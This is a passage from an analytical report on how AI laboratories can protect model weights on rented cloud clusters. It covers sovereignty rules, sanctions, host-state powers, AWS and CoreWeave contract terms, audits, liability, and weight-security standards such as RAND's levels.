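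The limits directly address the CLOUD Act's test. If Google has no right to the data and no way to get it, Google has nothing to hand over in response to an order. This is a much stronger position than a wholly owned subsidiary would have.

The American supplier still writes the software, however. Google places each update on a quarantined server, and Thales decides whether to install it. Thales also has access to the source code, so a hidden function would have to get past its engineers. The value of these checks is limited by how well Thales can review a continuous stream of changes to code it did not write.

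If the updates stopped, S3NS could run its cloud for 12 months without Google. Microsoft acknowledged that a break with its American technology would affect Bleu too, PPC Land reports. Philippe Limantour, Microsoft France's technology director, estimated that the risks of missing updates would take six months or more to become serious. Chatelain cited an ANSSI estimate that attackers need five days on average to find and exploit an unpatched flaw, and said other experts had told her 24 hours. Defences elsewhere in the system can give the operator more time, as Limantour said, but a year without patches would be dangerous for a cluster that holds valuable weights.

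### The EU's sovereignty levels and the proposed law

In October 2025 the European Commission published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework for its own purchases. The framework rates services on five levels by how much they depend on anyone outside the EU.

| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sovereignty | Non-EU parties have exclusive control under foreign law |
| 1 | Jurisdictional sovereignty | EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce, and control remains outside the EU |
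| 2 | Data sovereignty | EU law is enforceable, but important foreign dependencies remain |
| 3 | Digital resilience | EU parties have substantial influence, and foreign control is marginal |
| 4 | Full digital sovereignty | EU parties have complete control, with no critical foreign dependencies |

The Commission assesses a service against eight objectives, including its legal exposure, operations, technology and supply chain. A bidder must reach a minimum level on each objective, and a weighted score then helps rank the bids. The supply chain counts for 20% of that score and legal exposure for only 10%, so a customer who fears foreign orders should look at the level for legal exposure rather than the total score.

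The levels help a laboratory by separating questions that sales material combines. A service can keep its data in the EU under enforceable EU law and still depend on an American company for every update. But even at a high level, a government may be able to obtain the weights, since EU governments can issue orders too.

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services bought by public bodies. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November. A week earlier, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that lawmakers were pushing to reduce the EU's dependence on foreign cloud providers.

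Critics attack the proposal from opposite sides. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) gives the view of a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies have sales to protect, but they reasonably argue that a rule based on ownership can exclude a secure service and admit a less secure one. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion and Zuzanna Warso (2026) say they think the proposal is more likely to preserve the status quo. They object that it presents dependence on foreign providers as a matter of sovereignty but handles it as an information security risk.

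Neither outcome would directly help a private laboratory much, because the sovereignty rules concern public buyers. The rules could still affect what providers offer, as SecNumCloud did when it led Google to work with Thales.

### Orders to stop service

Sanctions and export controls can require a provider to stop serving a customer. Encryption does not prevent this, because the provider can close an account without reading the customer's data.

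The best-known example involves the International Criminal Court. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against the court's officials, and the US government imposed them on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and de Bilbao repeated this under oath a year later.

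Both accounts can be true, because the court kept its services while one sanctioned official lost his. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection. It is still disputed whether Microsoft made the decision or the court did so under pressure from the sanctions. The lesson for customers is much the same either way, since a provider can truthfully say it never cut off an organisation even if the organisation's head has lost access to his email.

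The sanctions later reached several of the court's judges, including Nicolas Guillou of France. Latombe asked each company whether it would serve him. Geraud de Lescazes confirmed that the judge could not open a Gmail account. David said that AWS's customers were mainly businesses and that he didn't know whether Guillou had an account.

European sanctions can have the same effect, even when neither the customer nor the provider is European. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the EU sanctioned the refiner. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service.

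At the French hearing, de Bilbao called the chance of a general shutdown extremely low or even nonexistent, and said it would be suicidal for a company with Microsoft's investments in Europe. That argument is persuasive about shutting down service to a whole continent, but much less so about cutting off one sanctioned customer, whose loss would cost the provider little.

David told the deputies that AWS could end services in its European cloud only with 12 months' notice, but the addendum promises less. The notice period applies only to closing the whole region, so it does not protect a single customer from suspension. If the closure is necessary to comply with law, AWS owes only as much notice as is reasonably practicable.

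Local subsidiaries may help more against sanctions than against disclosure orders. Most US sanctions bind American citizens and companies but not foreign-incorporated subsidiaries, so AWS's German companies might lawfully continue to serve a customer their US parent could not. The parent and its American staff could not take part. AWS says its European cloud can operate independently and indefinitely, but nobody has tested this arrangement in a real dispute.

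Export controls are harder to avoid because they still apply to American chips and software abroad. The US government can require a licence for replacement GPUs or updates even if a European company owns the cluster. A disconnected system would keep running, and a 100-day training run might finish before the lack of updates mattered much. A lack of replacement parts would matter sooner, because a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has dozens of failures a day.

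### An American laboratory on foreign soil

European governments worry that American companies control machines in Europe. An American laboratory that rents a cluster abroad has the opposite problem, because the host government controls the territory where the machines are. For example, OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would use a one-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building in Abu Dhabi.

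The host state can send inspectors or police into the building and give orders to the local operator and its staff. Governments routinely use such powers, even without hostile intent. Geraud de Lescazes said Google receives about 15,000 requests a year from authorities in France and answers 80% of them. Some countries can also demand encryption keys. In Britain, refusing a lawful order to hand one over is a crime.

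A government can also take control of the company. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. It suspended the measure in November. At the French hearing, Latombe asked AWS whether its contracts provided for the nationalisation of its sovereign cloud, or at least of its buildings and equipment, if Washington ordered it to stop service. Such a provision would reassure a French deputy but alarm an American laboratory with a training run on the same machines.

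International law generally lets a state take foreign-owned property for a public purpose if it pays compensation. An investment treaty may allow the owner to claim that money before an international tribunal, but the United States has no such treaty with the United Arab Emirates. Even if the owner were compensated for the chips, any copied weights would no longer be secret.

A host state can switch a cluster off more easily than it can seize it. In January 2022, for example, Kazakhstan's grid operator cut power to cryptocurrency miners during an electricity shortage. On-site generators help only as long as the host state allows fuel to reach them.

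A power cut stops the run but erases the weights from GPU memory, leaving only encrypted checkpoints. Officials who wanted the model would therefore keep the machines running and try to take over the control plane. Confidential computing would make this much harder, though the officials would have physical access and as much time as they liked. A laboratory can limit the damage by keeping its key service in another country and stopping the job at the first sign of interference, but its local staff might then face charges for obstructing a lawful search.

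The laboratory would lose the cluster, but moving the model out would be comparatively easy. At 10 gigabits a second, the 14-terabyte checkpoint from the earlier example would take about three hours to copy. AWS says that after Russia's invasion in 2022 it helped secure more than 10 petabytes of data from 42 Ukrainian government bodies, which is more than 700 times the size of the checkpoint.

An agreement between governments can offer protection that a cloud contract cannot. Under a 2017 treaty, Estonia keeps copies of state records in a Luxembourg data centre that Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent. That treaty covers a state's own data, but in 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would extend a similar idea to private customers, whose data in a Saudi data centre could come under another country's law. A laboratory protected by such a law would depend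 on the host state to keep the law in force, and on its own government to object if the host broke it.

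## Detecting a breach and obtaining a remedy

A laboratory that suspects its provider of breaking a promise has to establish what the contract required, prove what happened, and obtain a remedy worth having. The addendum to AWS's European Sovereign Cloud contract is a good example to study because AWS wrote it for customers who care about sovereignty and published it in full.

### What the wording lets a customer enforce

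In the addendum, AWS "represents and warrants" that only qualifying staff run the European cloud, and that it will follow the governance rules of its German parent company. Under American law, a company that warrants a fact is normally liable if the fact is untrue, however careful the company was. Luxembourg law governs the contracts of EU customers, and its courts similarly distinguish a duty to achieve a result from a duty to take proper care. The staff clause seems to impose a duty to achieve a result, so a customer could prove a breach by showing that one non-qualifying person had operated the service.

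AWS could still interpret the verb "operate" narrowly. *The underestimated innovation of the AWS European Sovereign Cloud*, a post on a developers' site, summarises an AWS white paper as allowing the European staff to consult specialists elsewhere in the world, subject to policies and monitoring. If a specialist in Seattle told a technician in Brandenburg which commands to type, AWS could argue that only the technician had operated the cloud.

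AWS makes other commitments without the word "warrants". It states as a fact that its staff outside the EU have no access to customers' content, and its service terms describe the Nitro System's exclusion of staff in the same way. A court would probably treat these statements as promises because they are part of a contract. But the general AWS Customer Agreement provides the services "as is" and disclaims any warranty that content will be secure. AWS could argue that a plain description does not override this disclaimer. The customer could reply that the addendum and the service terms take precedence over the general agreement where they conflict.

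AWS's security promise is weaker. It will take "reasonable and appropriate measures" "designed to help" customers secure their content. An annex lists measures in similar terms, such as physical safeguards "designed to prevent" unauthorised access. A theft alone would therefore not prove a breach of contract. The laboratory would have to show that the measures were unreasonable, and AWS would hold most of the evidence. AWS may also replace individual measures as long as the overall level of security does not fall, so a customer can't insist on a particular control.

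AWS can change the general agreement by posting a new version, which binds every customer who keeps using the service. A laboratory in the middle of a training run can't stop using the service to avoid a change. ConductAtlas, a site that compares versions of such terms, recorded a version dated 18 May 2026, and AWS updated the agreement again on 1 June. The June revision may have been minor, since it coincided with a new contracting company for Mexico. The addendum has no amendment clause of its own, so it is unclear whether AWS could replace it in the same way. *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, a guide from the law firm Baker Donelson, rates commitments that a provider can change alone as materially weaker than technical controls that a customer can enforce and audit.

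### Whether model weights count as "Customer Data"

In the addendum, "Your Content" covers data that the customer transfers to AWS and "any computational results" that the customer derives from it. Trained weights are computational results, so they are Your Content, and the promises on location, staff access and security apply to them.

AWS's promises on incident notices and audits are in Annex 1, which uses the term "Customer Data" and defines it as personal data that the customer uploads. Model weights seem to fall outside this definition because they are not obviously personal data and because the cluster produces them rather than receiving them as an upload.

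A laboratory could contest the first point by arguing that its weights are personal data. Models sometimes memorise names and other details from their training data, and in December 2024 the European Data Protection Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. But winning this argument would be awkward for the laboratory, because people could then demand that it erase their data from the model.

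If the definition does exclude weights, AWS has not expressly promised to tell a laboratory that somebody stole its model. For personal data, AWS promises notice "without undue delay" after it becomes aware of a security incident, but sets no deadline in hours. For other content, it promises to maintain plans for detecting, investigating and reporting incidents, but does not specify that it will report them to the customer. If a theft also took personal data from the training set, AWS would have to notify the laboratory about that data.

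EU law fills part of this gap. The NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires cloud providers to report significant incidents to national authorities and, where appropriate, to inform customers of incidents likely to affect the service. But secretly copying a file does not interrupt the service, so a provider might conclude that it did not have to notify the laboratory.

Even a broader definition would not require AWS to report every breach. The annex defines an incident as a failure of AWS's security that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of data, or to unauthorised access. If an unqualified technician worked a night shift and took nothing, AWS would have broken its staff warranty, but the annex would not require it to report the breach.

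A laboratory can fix most of this by negotiating a one-sentence contract term that extends the annex's notice and audit clauses to Your Content.

### Who chooses the auditor

Under the annex, outside professionals audit AWS's security at least once a year, "at AWS's selection and expense". AWS gives customers the resulting report on written request if they sign a confidentiality agreement. Customers exercise their own right to audit by instructing AWS to arrange this same audit. A customer may ask for something different, such as sending its own inspector on site, but AWS may decline, and the customer may then terminate the contract.

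That entitlement adds little, because the general agreement already allows a customer to close its account at any time for any reason. It might help a laboratory that has committed to years of spending and wants to leave without paying the remainder, but the annex does not provide for such a release.

The GDPR requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to allow audits, including inspections, by the customer or an auditor the customer appoints. This gives customers a stronger basis for auditing the handling of personal data than the contract does. No comparable law gives a laboratory the right to inspect the machines that hold its weights.

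Governments can have a cloud provider evaluated by an examiner the provider did not choose. In September 2026 AWS announced that NATO had approved its services for work classified as NATO Restricted in all member states. Stanciuc (2026), in *AWS becomes the first cloud provider cleared for NATO Restricted work*, reports that the approval followed an evaluation by the CCN, Spain's national cryptology centre. Such an agency does not depend on AWS for contracts. A private laboratory can't commission such an evaluation, but it can ask whether one covers the services it plans to rent and negotiate for an auditor that both sides choose.

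### What a report on sovereignty controls can establish

Ordinary security standards do not cover whether a cloud's staff live in the EU. AWS therefore wrote its own criteria, the Sovereign Reference Framework, which covers the independence of the company's governance, control of operations, data residency and technical isolation. AWS maps each criterion to specific controls, which an outside auditor then tests. Customers can download the framework after logging in.

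AWS says in a blog post that it "treats each criterion as binding", but a customer that wants to rely on the framework should have AWS attach it to the contract. AWS also chose the criteria, so an auditor can find full compliance even if the framework omits something the laboratory cares about, such as who writes the firmware.

The first audit results came out in 2026, after the European cloud opened in January. They include a report under SOC 2, an American auditing standard for service companies, and one under C5, the German government's standard for clouds. AWS describes both as Type 1 reports, in which the auditor judges whether the controls are suitably designed and in place on a given date. A Type 1 report can't show that staff followed the rules over the preceding months. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually six to twelve months. heise online's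 *AWS European Sovereign Cloud receives first compliance certifications* also describes the reports as Type 1 and calls the framework "in-house". AWS has also promised evidence that the controls work in operation.

Even a Type 2 report rests on samples. Suppose provider staff log in to a system 10,000 times in a year, and on ten of those occasions the person does not meet the staff rule. An auditor checks 60 logins chosen at random. The chance of missing all ten is about:

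0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 0.94

The auditor would therefore have a 94% chance of missing every violation. If one login in ten broke the rule, that chance would fall to about 0.2%. Sampling is much better at detecting widespread rule-breaking by staff than at catching one bribed administrator.

Reports also arrive late. According to AWS's *SOC* page, AWS publishes SOC 2 reports for its global cloud twice a year, each covering the previous twelve months and released nine to ten weeks after the period ends. The first report to cover a violation on 1 April would be for the period ending on 30 September and would come out in early December, eight months later. The addendum promises an audit only once a year, so with the same publishing delay, the wait could reach about 14 months. AWS issues monthly letters to cover the time since the last report, but such letters normally contain the company's own assurance and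 no new testing by the auditor.

A laboratory needs to check that a report covers the services its training run uses. The first two reports on the European cloud cover 69 services. On its compliance page, AWS lists its virtual computers, key service, object storage and managed Kubernetes among those in scope. Customers may also use services that are not on the list. Auditors test new features of a listed service "at the next opportunity for assessment", so a laboratory that rents a new type of accelerator soon after launch may finish a 100-day run before any auditor has examined the accelerator.

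Within these limits, the reports are useful. A qualified outsider has checked that the companies, staff rules and barriers AWS describes exist, and AWS has committed itself to a detailed account of its controls. If that account proved false, a customer could cite a precise statement in court.

### The evidence for each promise

The table applies these questions to the main terms providers offer, on the assumption that the laboratory uses the strongest evidence currently available for each term.

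| Promise | Evidence | Who produces it | Can the customer check it alone? | How long a breach could go unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key custody: the provider can't use the master key without the customer's permission | Log of requests to an external HSM | The customer's own HSM | Yes for the master key, no for data keys already released | Minutes for an odd request, if somebody watches the log; indefinitely for a copied data key |
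| Operator exclusion: the provider's staff can't read a running workload | Design review and attestation | A reviewer the provider pays; the maker of the chip or server | Partly, since attestation identifies the software that started | Until the next attestation for altered firmware; indefinitely for a hidden function in approved software |
| Staff: only people who meet the contract's definition run the cloud | Audit report based on personnel and access records | An auditor the provider selects | No | About 14 months until an annual report, and years if the sample misses it |
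| Location: content stays in the named territory | Timed signals for chips; the provider's network records and audit report for files | The customer's landmark servers; the provider and its auditor | Yes for chips, if the customer can run the test on them; no for files | Until the next test for a moved chip; indefinitely for a copied file |
| Exclusivity: nobody else uses the hardware | Inventory matched to the chips' identity keys, and assignment history | The customer for machines it is running; the provider for the rest | Partly | Until the next inventory for a swapped machine; indefinitely for use between the customer's runs |

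The customer can check a promise without the provider's help when the evidence comes from something the customer controls or from a signature the provider can't forge. Staff rules produce neither kind of evidence, which helps explain why Microsoft had used digital escorts for nearly ten years when the practice surprised the Defense Department. In the other rows, the breaches that could stay hidden indefinitely mostly involve copying, which leaves the original in place.

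### Leaving the provider

Either side may terminate the general agreement if the other commits a material breach and does not cure it within 30 days of notice. No provider can cure the theft of a model, but the customer does not have to wait 30 days, because it can close its account at any time. It then has 30 days to retrieve its content, provided it has paid everything it owes. The annex allows 90 days for personal data, another difference that follows from the definition of Customer Data.

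A customer running ordinary software can realistically threaten to leave its provider. Airbus is moving 70 of its most critical applications from AWS to the French provider Scaleway (Stanciuc, 2026, *Airbus moves critical apps off AWS to a French cloud*). The EU's Data Act also limits how long a provider can delay a customer that wants to switch, and AWS incorporates the Act into its service terms where it applies.

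A laboratory could not credibly threaten to leave its provider over a staff violation on day 60 of a 100-day run, because the provider knows how hard it would be to move. The laboratory can copy its checkpoint to another provider in a few hours, but it also needs somewhere to continue training. For the earlier example of a 100,000-accelerator run, it would need a second cluster of that size on one network, with enough power, while other laboratories are competing for the same chips. If the new cluster used a different kind of chip, say Nvidia GPUs instead of Trainium, engineers would have to adapt and retune the training software. A laboratory delayed by six months could lose its place in the market, and it would still not get the stolen weights back.

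The laboratory also cannot put pressure on AWS by withholding rent, because customers agree to pay "without setoff or counterclaim", which means they must pay in full and pursue any claim separately. AWS may end the standard agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice, which is less than a third of the time the example run takes, so a laboratory should not start a long run under that clause.

A right to terminate is more useful if the customer can exercise it in stages. A laboratory could reserve the right to finish the current run, move its archive at once, and cancel later chip deliveries without penalty. The provider would then lose future revenue, but the laboratory would not have to abandon its own project.

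### Damages for a stolen model

To win damages, a laboratory would first have to prove that the provider's breach caused the theft. Many of the laboratory's own employees can usually access the weights, and under the general agreement customers are responsible for activity under their accounts unless AWS's breach caused it. Suspiciously similar answers from a rival model are weak evidence of theft, because a competitor can produce them by training on the original model's answers, without access to its weights. The provider owns the records that could settle the question, such as the log of administrative commands on a server.

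Proving the amount of the loss is also hard. The laboratory still has its model, and there is no market price for exclusive possession of one. It could claim what the model cost to train, what a buyer would have paid for a licence, or the profits it lost to the thief. These methods can give very different figures, and all of them depend on what the thief did with the copy, which the laboratory may never learn. Newer models also reduce the value of old ones within months.

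AWS's standard terms rule out much of what a laboratory might claim after a breach. In the general agreement, each side excludes liability for "the value of your content", as well as for lost profits, revenues, customers and goodwill. Trained weights are Your Content, so the exclusion covers their value. The laboratory could still claim other direct losses, such as the cost of investigating the break-in.

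Those claims are subject to a cap, which is the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months for the services "that gave rise to the liability". At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, the example run would cost:

240,000,000 accelerator-hours × $2 = $480 million

If the thief read the weights from the accelerators, the cap might be close to that sum. If the thief took a checkpoint from storage, AWS could argue that only the storage service gave rise to the liability. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping a hundred 14-terabyte checkpoints for a year costs:

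100 × 14,000 GB × $0.02 × 12 = $336,000

The cap that applies to the theft of the same model could therefore differ by a factor of more than 1,400, depending on where the thief found it.

The addendum overrides the general agreement where the two conflict, but it has no clause on liability, so the exclusions and the cap still apply, even to a breach of the staff warranty.

Customers in the EU contract with AWS's Luxembourg company and get an exception to both the exclusions and the cap, neither of which protects a party from liability for its own "gross negligence or willful misconduct". A laboratory in Paris could seek the full value of its model if AWS had knowingly let unqualified people into the system. The claim would be harder to win if one employee had stolen the weights for a foreign government, because AWS would say that the misconduct was the employee's and not its own. A laboratory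 in San Francisco would normally contract with the American company and would not get this exception.

The choice of contracting company also determines whom the customer can sue for breach of contract. Under AWS's service terms, only that company has obligations to the customer, so the German companies behind the European cloud are not parties. In the addendum, AWS accepts responsibility when unaffiliated subcontractors cause it to break its promises. It accepts no liability for failures due to causes beyond its reasonable control, including "acts or orders of government".

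People outside the contract have no claim under it. If criminals used a stolen model to attack a hospital, the hospital could not rely on AWS's promises to the laboratory. It might sue AWS on other grounds, and AWS could then try to make the laboratory pay for its defence, because customers agree to cover many third-party claims connected with their use of the service.

### What a court can order

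Before anyone has calculated a loss, a court can forbid a company to use stolen weights, order it to delete them, or require a provider to preserve its logs. Under the American version of AWS's agreement, disputes go to private arbitration, but either side may ask a court to stop the misuse of intellectual property. Customers of AWS's Luxembourg company take disputes to the courts of Luxembourg City.

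The laboratory can also sue the thief under trade secret law if it took reasonable steps to keep the weights secret. In extraordinary circumstances, a United States judge may order property seized before the accused learns of the case. These remedies are valuable against a competitor with offices and bank accounts in the same country, but they have almost no effect on a foreign intelligence service or on somebody who has already published the weights.

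Even when the defendant is within a court's reach, a judge may need days to grant an urgent order, while the two terabytes of weights in the earlier example can be copied out in 27 minutes. The most valuable order against the provider is often one to preserve evidence, because routine deletion can remove access logs before the laboratory knows it needs them. A contract can protect the logs sooner by requiring the provider to keep them for several years and hand over copies on request.

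### Penalties when the customer is a government

A government that buys cloud services has remedies that a private customer lacks. Under the US False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes false claims for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. In May 2025, for example, Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought Raytheon's cybersecurity business, agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle allegations that Raytheon had not met cybersecurity rules in defence contracts. An agency can also bar a dishonest contractor from new federal work.

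The act also helps with detection, because an insider who brings a successful case receives part of the money recovered. The former Raytheon engineering director who reported the matter got about $1.5 million. A technician who sees foreign colleagues using a forbidden account therefore has a financial reason to report it, which annual audits don't provide. But the government has to prove that the contractor knew its claims were false, and the contractor has a good defence if the rule was vague or the agency approved its security plan.

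European authorities can fine a provider up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for unlawfully transferring personal data abroad, and public buyers can exclude companies that performed earlier contracts badly. Baker Donelson notes that public bodies in France and Germany have begun to require certified sovereign clouds for sensitive work. A provider that lost its certificate could therefore also lose those customers. A private laboratory benefits from this pressure only indirectly, because fines go to the state and weights are mostly not the data these rules protect. The laboratory can still copy the American incentive by offering a reward to provider staff who report violations, if the provider agrees in the contract not to punish them.

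### Reputation and bargaining power

The published terms may make providers look less accountable than they are. *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* reports that Amazon plans to invest more than €7.8 billion in Germany. Amazon will earn a return on that money only if customers believe its promises about staff and location, and one proven violation could drive them to competitors. Amazon has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so a theft of Anthropic's weights from an Amazon cluster would hurt Amazon as a shareholder too.

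This is a strong reason to expect the company as a whole to behave honestly. It protects less well against a single employee, who does not suffer the damage to the company's reputation. It also depends on breaches becoming known, and a provider that finds a small violation may be tempted to keep quiet because publicity would be so damaging. Microsoft remained a supplier to the Defense Department after the escort story broke, which suggests that a customer who depends on a provider may tolerate a lot.

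Large customers also don't have to accept the standard contract. The addendum allows a separate agreement between AWS and the customer, and a laboratory that rents a whole campus will almost certainly have one. These agreements are mostly secret, so the leading laboratories may already have much better terms than the published ones.

Liability is probably the hardest subject to negotiate, because no provider is likely to accept unlimited liability for an asset that could be worth more than the entire contract. A common compromise in technology contracts is a separate, higher cap for breaches of confidentiality. The laboratory should also insist that the exclusion for the value of its content does not apply to these breaches. The contract can also set a fixed payment for each violation, such as $1 million for every unqualified person who gets access, so that the laboratory has to prove only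 the violation, not the loss. American courts enforce such sums if they are a reasonable estimate of the harm, and Luxembourg judges can reduce them if clearly excessive.

A laboratory has the most bargaining power before it signs, when several providers want its business and none has yet installed its chips. It has much less once it has tuned its software to one provider's cluster and begun a run there. It should settle the audit rights, the frozen text of the terms and the fixed payments in the first contract, and make each later expansion of the cluster conditional on the provider's record of complying with them.

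## Applying the terms to a frontier training cluster

Most negotiated agreements between laboratories and cloud providers are secret, but securities law required CoreWeave, a listed company that rents out AI chips, to file its contract with OpenAI publicly, although it could black out parts of the text.

### What OpenAI obtained from CoreWeave

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI dates from May 2025 and covers bare-metal machines. By September, CoreWeave (2025) put the total value of its deals with OpenAI at about $22.4 billion and said the newest would power the training of OpenAI's most advanced next-generation models.

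The contract protects anything that OpenAI uploads, creates, modifies or stores in its environment. Trained weights clearly qualify, so OpenAI avoids the gap in AWS's addendum between "Your Content" and "Customer Data". CoreWeave may look at this data only when the law compels it to, with no exception for maintenance or support. CoreWeave's earlier *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, from December 2023, gave Meta much less protection.

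| Subject | OpenAI, 2025 | Meta, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's access to customer data | Only under legal compulsion | Also to provide the service, investigate security problems and answer support requests |
| Usage statistics | Only on CoreWeave's own performance | Any internal business purpose, if the statistics do not identify Meta |
| Changes to the service | OpenAI must consent to any change in the technical specifications | Reasonable efforts to give notice and consult |
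| Suspension | Only for listed causes | At CoreWeave's discretion for emergency maintenance or network security |
| Liability for a breach of confidentiality | No cap | No cap, but a security breach does not count as a breach of confidentiality |
| Liability for a breach of the security terms | Separate cap, amount redacted | Separate cap, amount redacted |

Part of the difference comes from the product, since CoreWeave manages less of the software on a bare-metal machine. But OpenAI's terms show that a large customer can get protections that AWS's standard contract lacks. OpenAI may test CoreWeave's systems by trying to break into them, provided it hands over the results. If OpenAI wants stricter security than the contract sets, CoreWeave must supply it at cost plus a margin, unless that is impracticable.

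The hardest argument after a theft would probably be over the liability clause. If a CoreWeave employee copied the weights, OpenAI could call it a breach of confidentiality and claim uncapped damages. If a hacker got in through a badly secured CoreWeave server, CoreWeave would call it a breach of the security standards, which is subject to the redacted cap.

The visible text has no clause on encryption keys, staff nationality or data location. Such clauses may be in the order forms or the security standards exhibit, which the contract lists but the filing omits. CoreWeave also redacted its deadline for reporting incidents and the names of the subcontractors OpenAI has approved. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) publicly sets out the safeguards required of a different group of suppliers, professional services consultants.

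CoreWeave's technicians do the hands-on repairs, and nothing in the visible text requires OpenAI's staff to be present. CoreWeave warrants that the service is free of liens that would restrict OpenAI's use. The warranty gives OpenAI a claim against CoreWeave but does not bind CoreWeave's lenders.

### The other large deals

Anthropic rents from all three of the biggest cloud companies. It uses Amazon's Rainier cluster. In October 2025 it announced that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs, and a month later it committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Because Anthropic uses Rainier through EC2, AWS's standard promise about Nitro servers would apply there unless a private agreement replaces it. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, has written that he "cannot say anything about specific partnerships".

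OpenAI's position with Microsoft is unusual because Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, under terms the two companies announced in October 2025. Terms that keep Microsoft's staff away from the weights would still protect OpenAI against a rogue employee, but Microsoft as a company has much less reason to steal them.

The partners' announcement of G42's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi named OpenAI and Oracle as the operators, so American companies would run the machines in the UAE. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met strict security and reporting requirements. G42 owes those reports to the US government, so a laboratory that wants to see them, or to sue if G42 breaks the rules, needs the same requirements in its own contract.

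### Whether a provider's employees count as insiders

Several laboratories have published safety frameworks that set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to document how its models would meet its security standard even in a third-party partner's environment. The standard, called ASL-3, was meant to stop most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. It excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning those who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic (2026) records that it widened this exclusion in May 2025, the month it first applied the standard.

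Oliver Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop competing models, and their executives could send people to the machines that hold Anthropic's weights. He reasoned that if the policy covers corporate espionage teams, it must also cover teams from these three companies.

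Clinton replied that Anthropic applies the ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the threat was out of scope because he counted people with authorised access at a partner company as insiders. Habryka objected that this reading would exclude about 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had understood the policy to exclude 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights.

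Habryka has the better argument about the wording, since the policy referred to access to *systems that process* weights, which a technician can have without permission to touch the weights themselves. Karnofsky wrote that he was not sure why Anthropic had worded it that way. Karnofsky is more convincing about the danger from executives, who would risk prison and their company's cloud business. Even Habryka guessed that there was only about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

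The exclusion matters more for ordinary provider staff than for executives. If Karnofsky's reading is right, a laboratory could meet its published standard and still be unable to stop a bribed administrator at its cloud provider, the kind of insider that sovereign and dedicated terms are mainly supposed to stop. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by contrast, includes sophisticated insiders in its threat model for frontier training sites.

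Anthropic replaced the disputed policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by May. The new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A separate document, described in Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, covers how the company protects weights, and Anthropic uses it to comply with California's SB 53. That law requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against internal and external parties, so a developer can't leave out a cloud provider by saying the provider's staff aren't insiders.

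### RAND's five levels

In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which gave laboratories and governments a common scale of security levels (SLs). Each level is defined by the attackers that a system at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
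| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

RAND advised laboratories to keep the weights on fewer systems, give fewer people access to them, set up insider-threat programmes and adopt confidential computing. It considered SL5 out of reach at the time. Anthropic (2026) cited that judgement when it explained why it could not promise the strongest protections on its own. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

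*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), a preliminary draft, is the most detailed later work. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though they did not necessarily endorse the result. Under the draft, the weights are kept in an enclave inside a network with no outside connection. Each enclave occupies a single site, runs only tested and signed code, and has a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Transfers too large for that limit have to go on encrypted drives.

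Two authorised people must be present in the protected area at all times. Only people with the highest of five levels of vetting may enter without an escort, and vendors always need one. The building needs double-door entrances and shielding to contain stray radio signals, which an attacker could otherwise record and decode.

Thiergart and colleagues also find current chips inadequate. On Nvidia's Blackwell, the GPU relies on the main processor's protected mode to isolate its memory and check its code. They want a chip that can block the host's access on its own and that resists physical tampering. Chip makers have to design such features before production, so a laboratory would have to ask for them years before it signs a lease.

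A laboratory renting a cluster could still copy some of the draft into its contract. It could require escorts and two-person access for the rooms that hold its servers, and test a sample of the accelerators before accepting delivery. It could not easily add radio shielding to a finished building. NIST may eventually offer a more modest benchmark. The first draft of its guide to AI data centre security proposes basic recommendations, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

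### How experts ranked confidential computing

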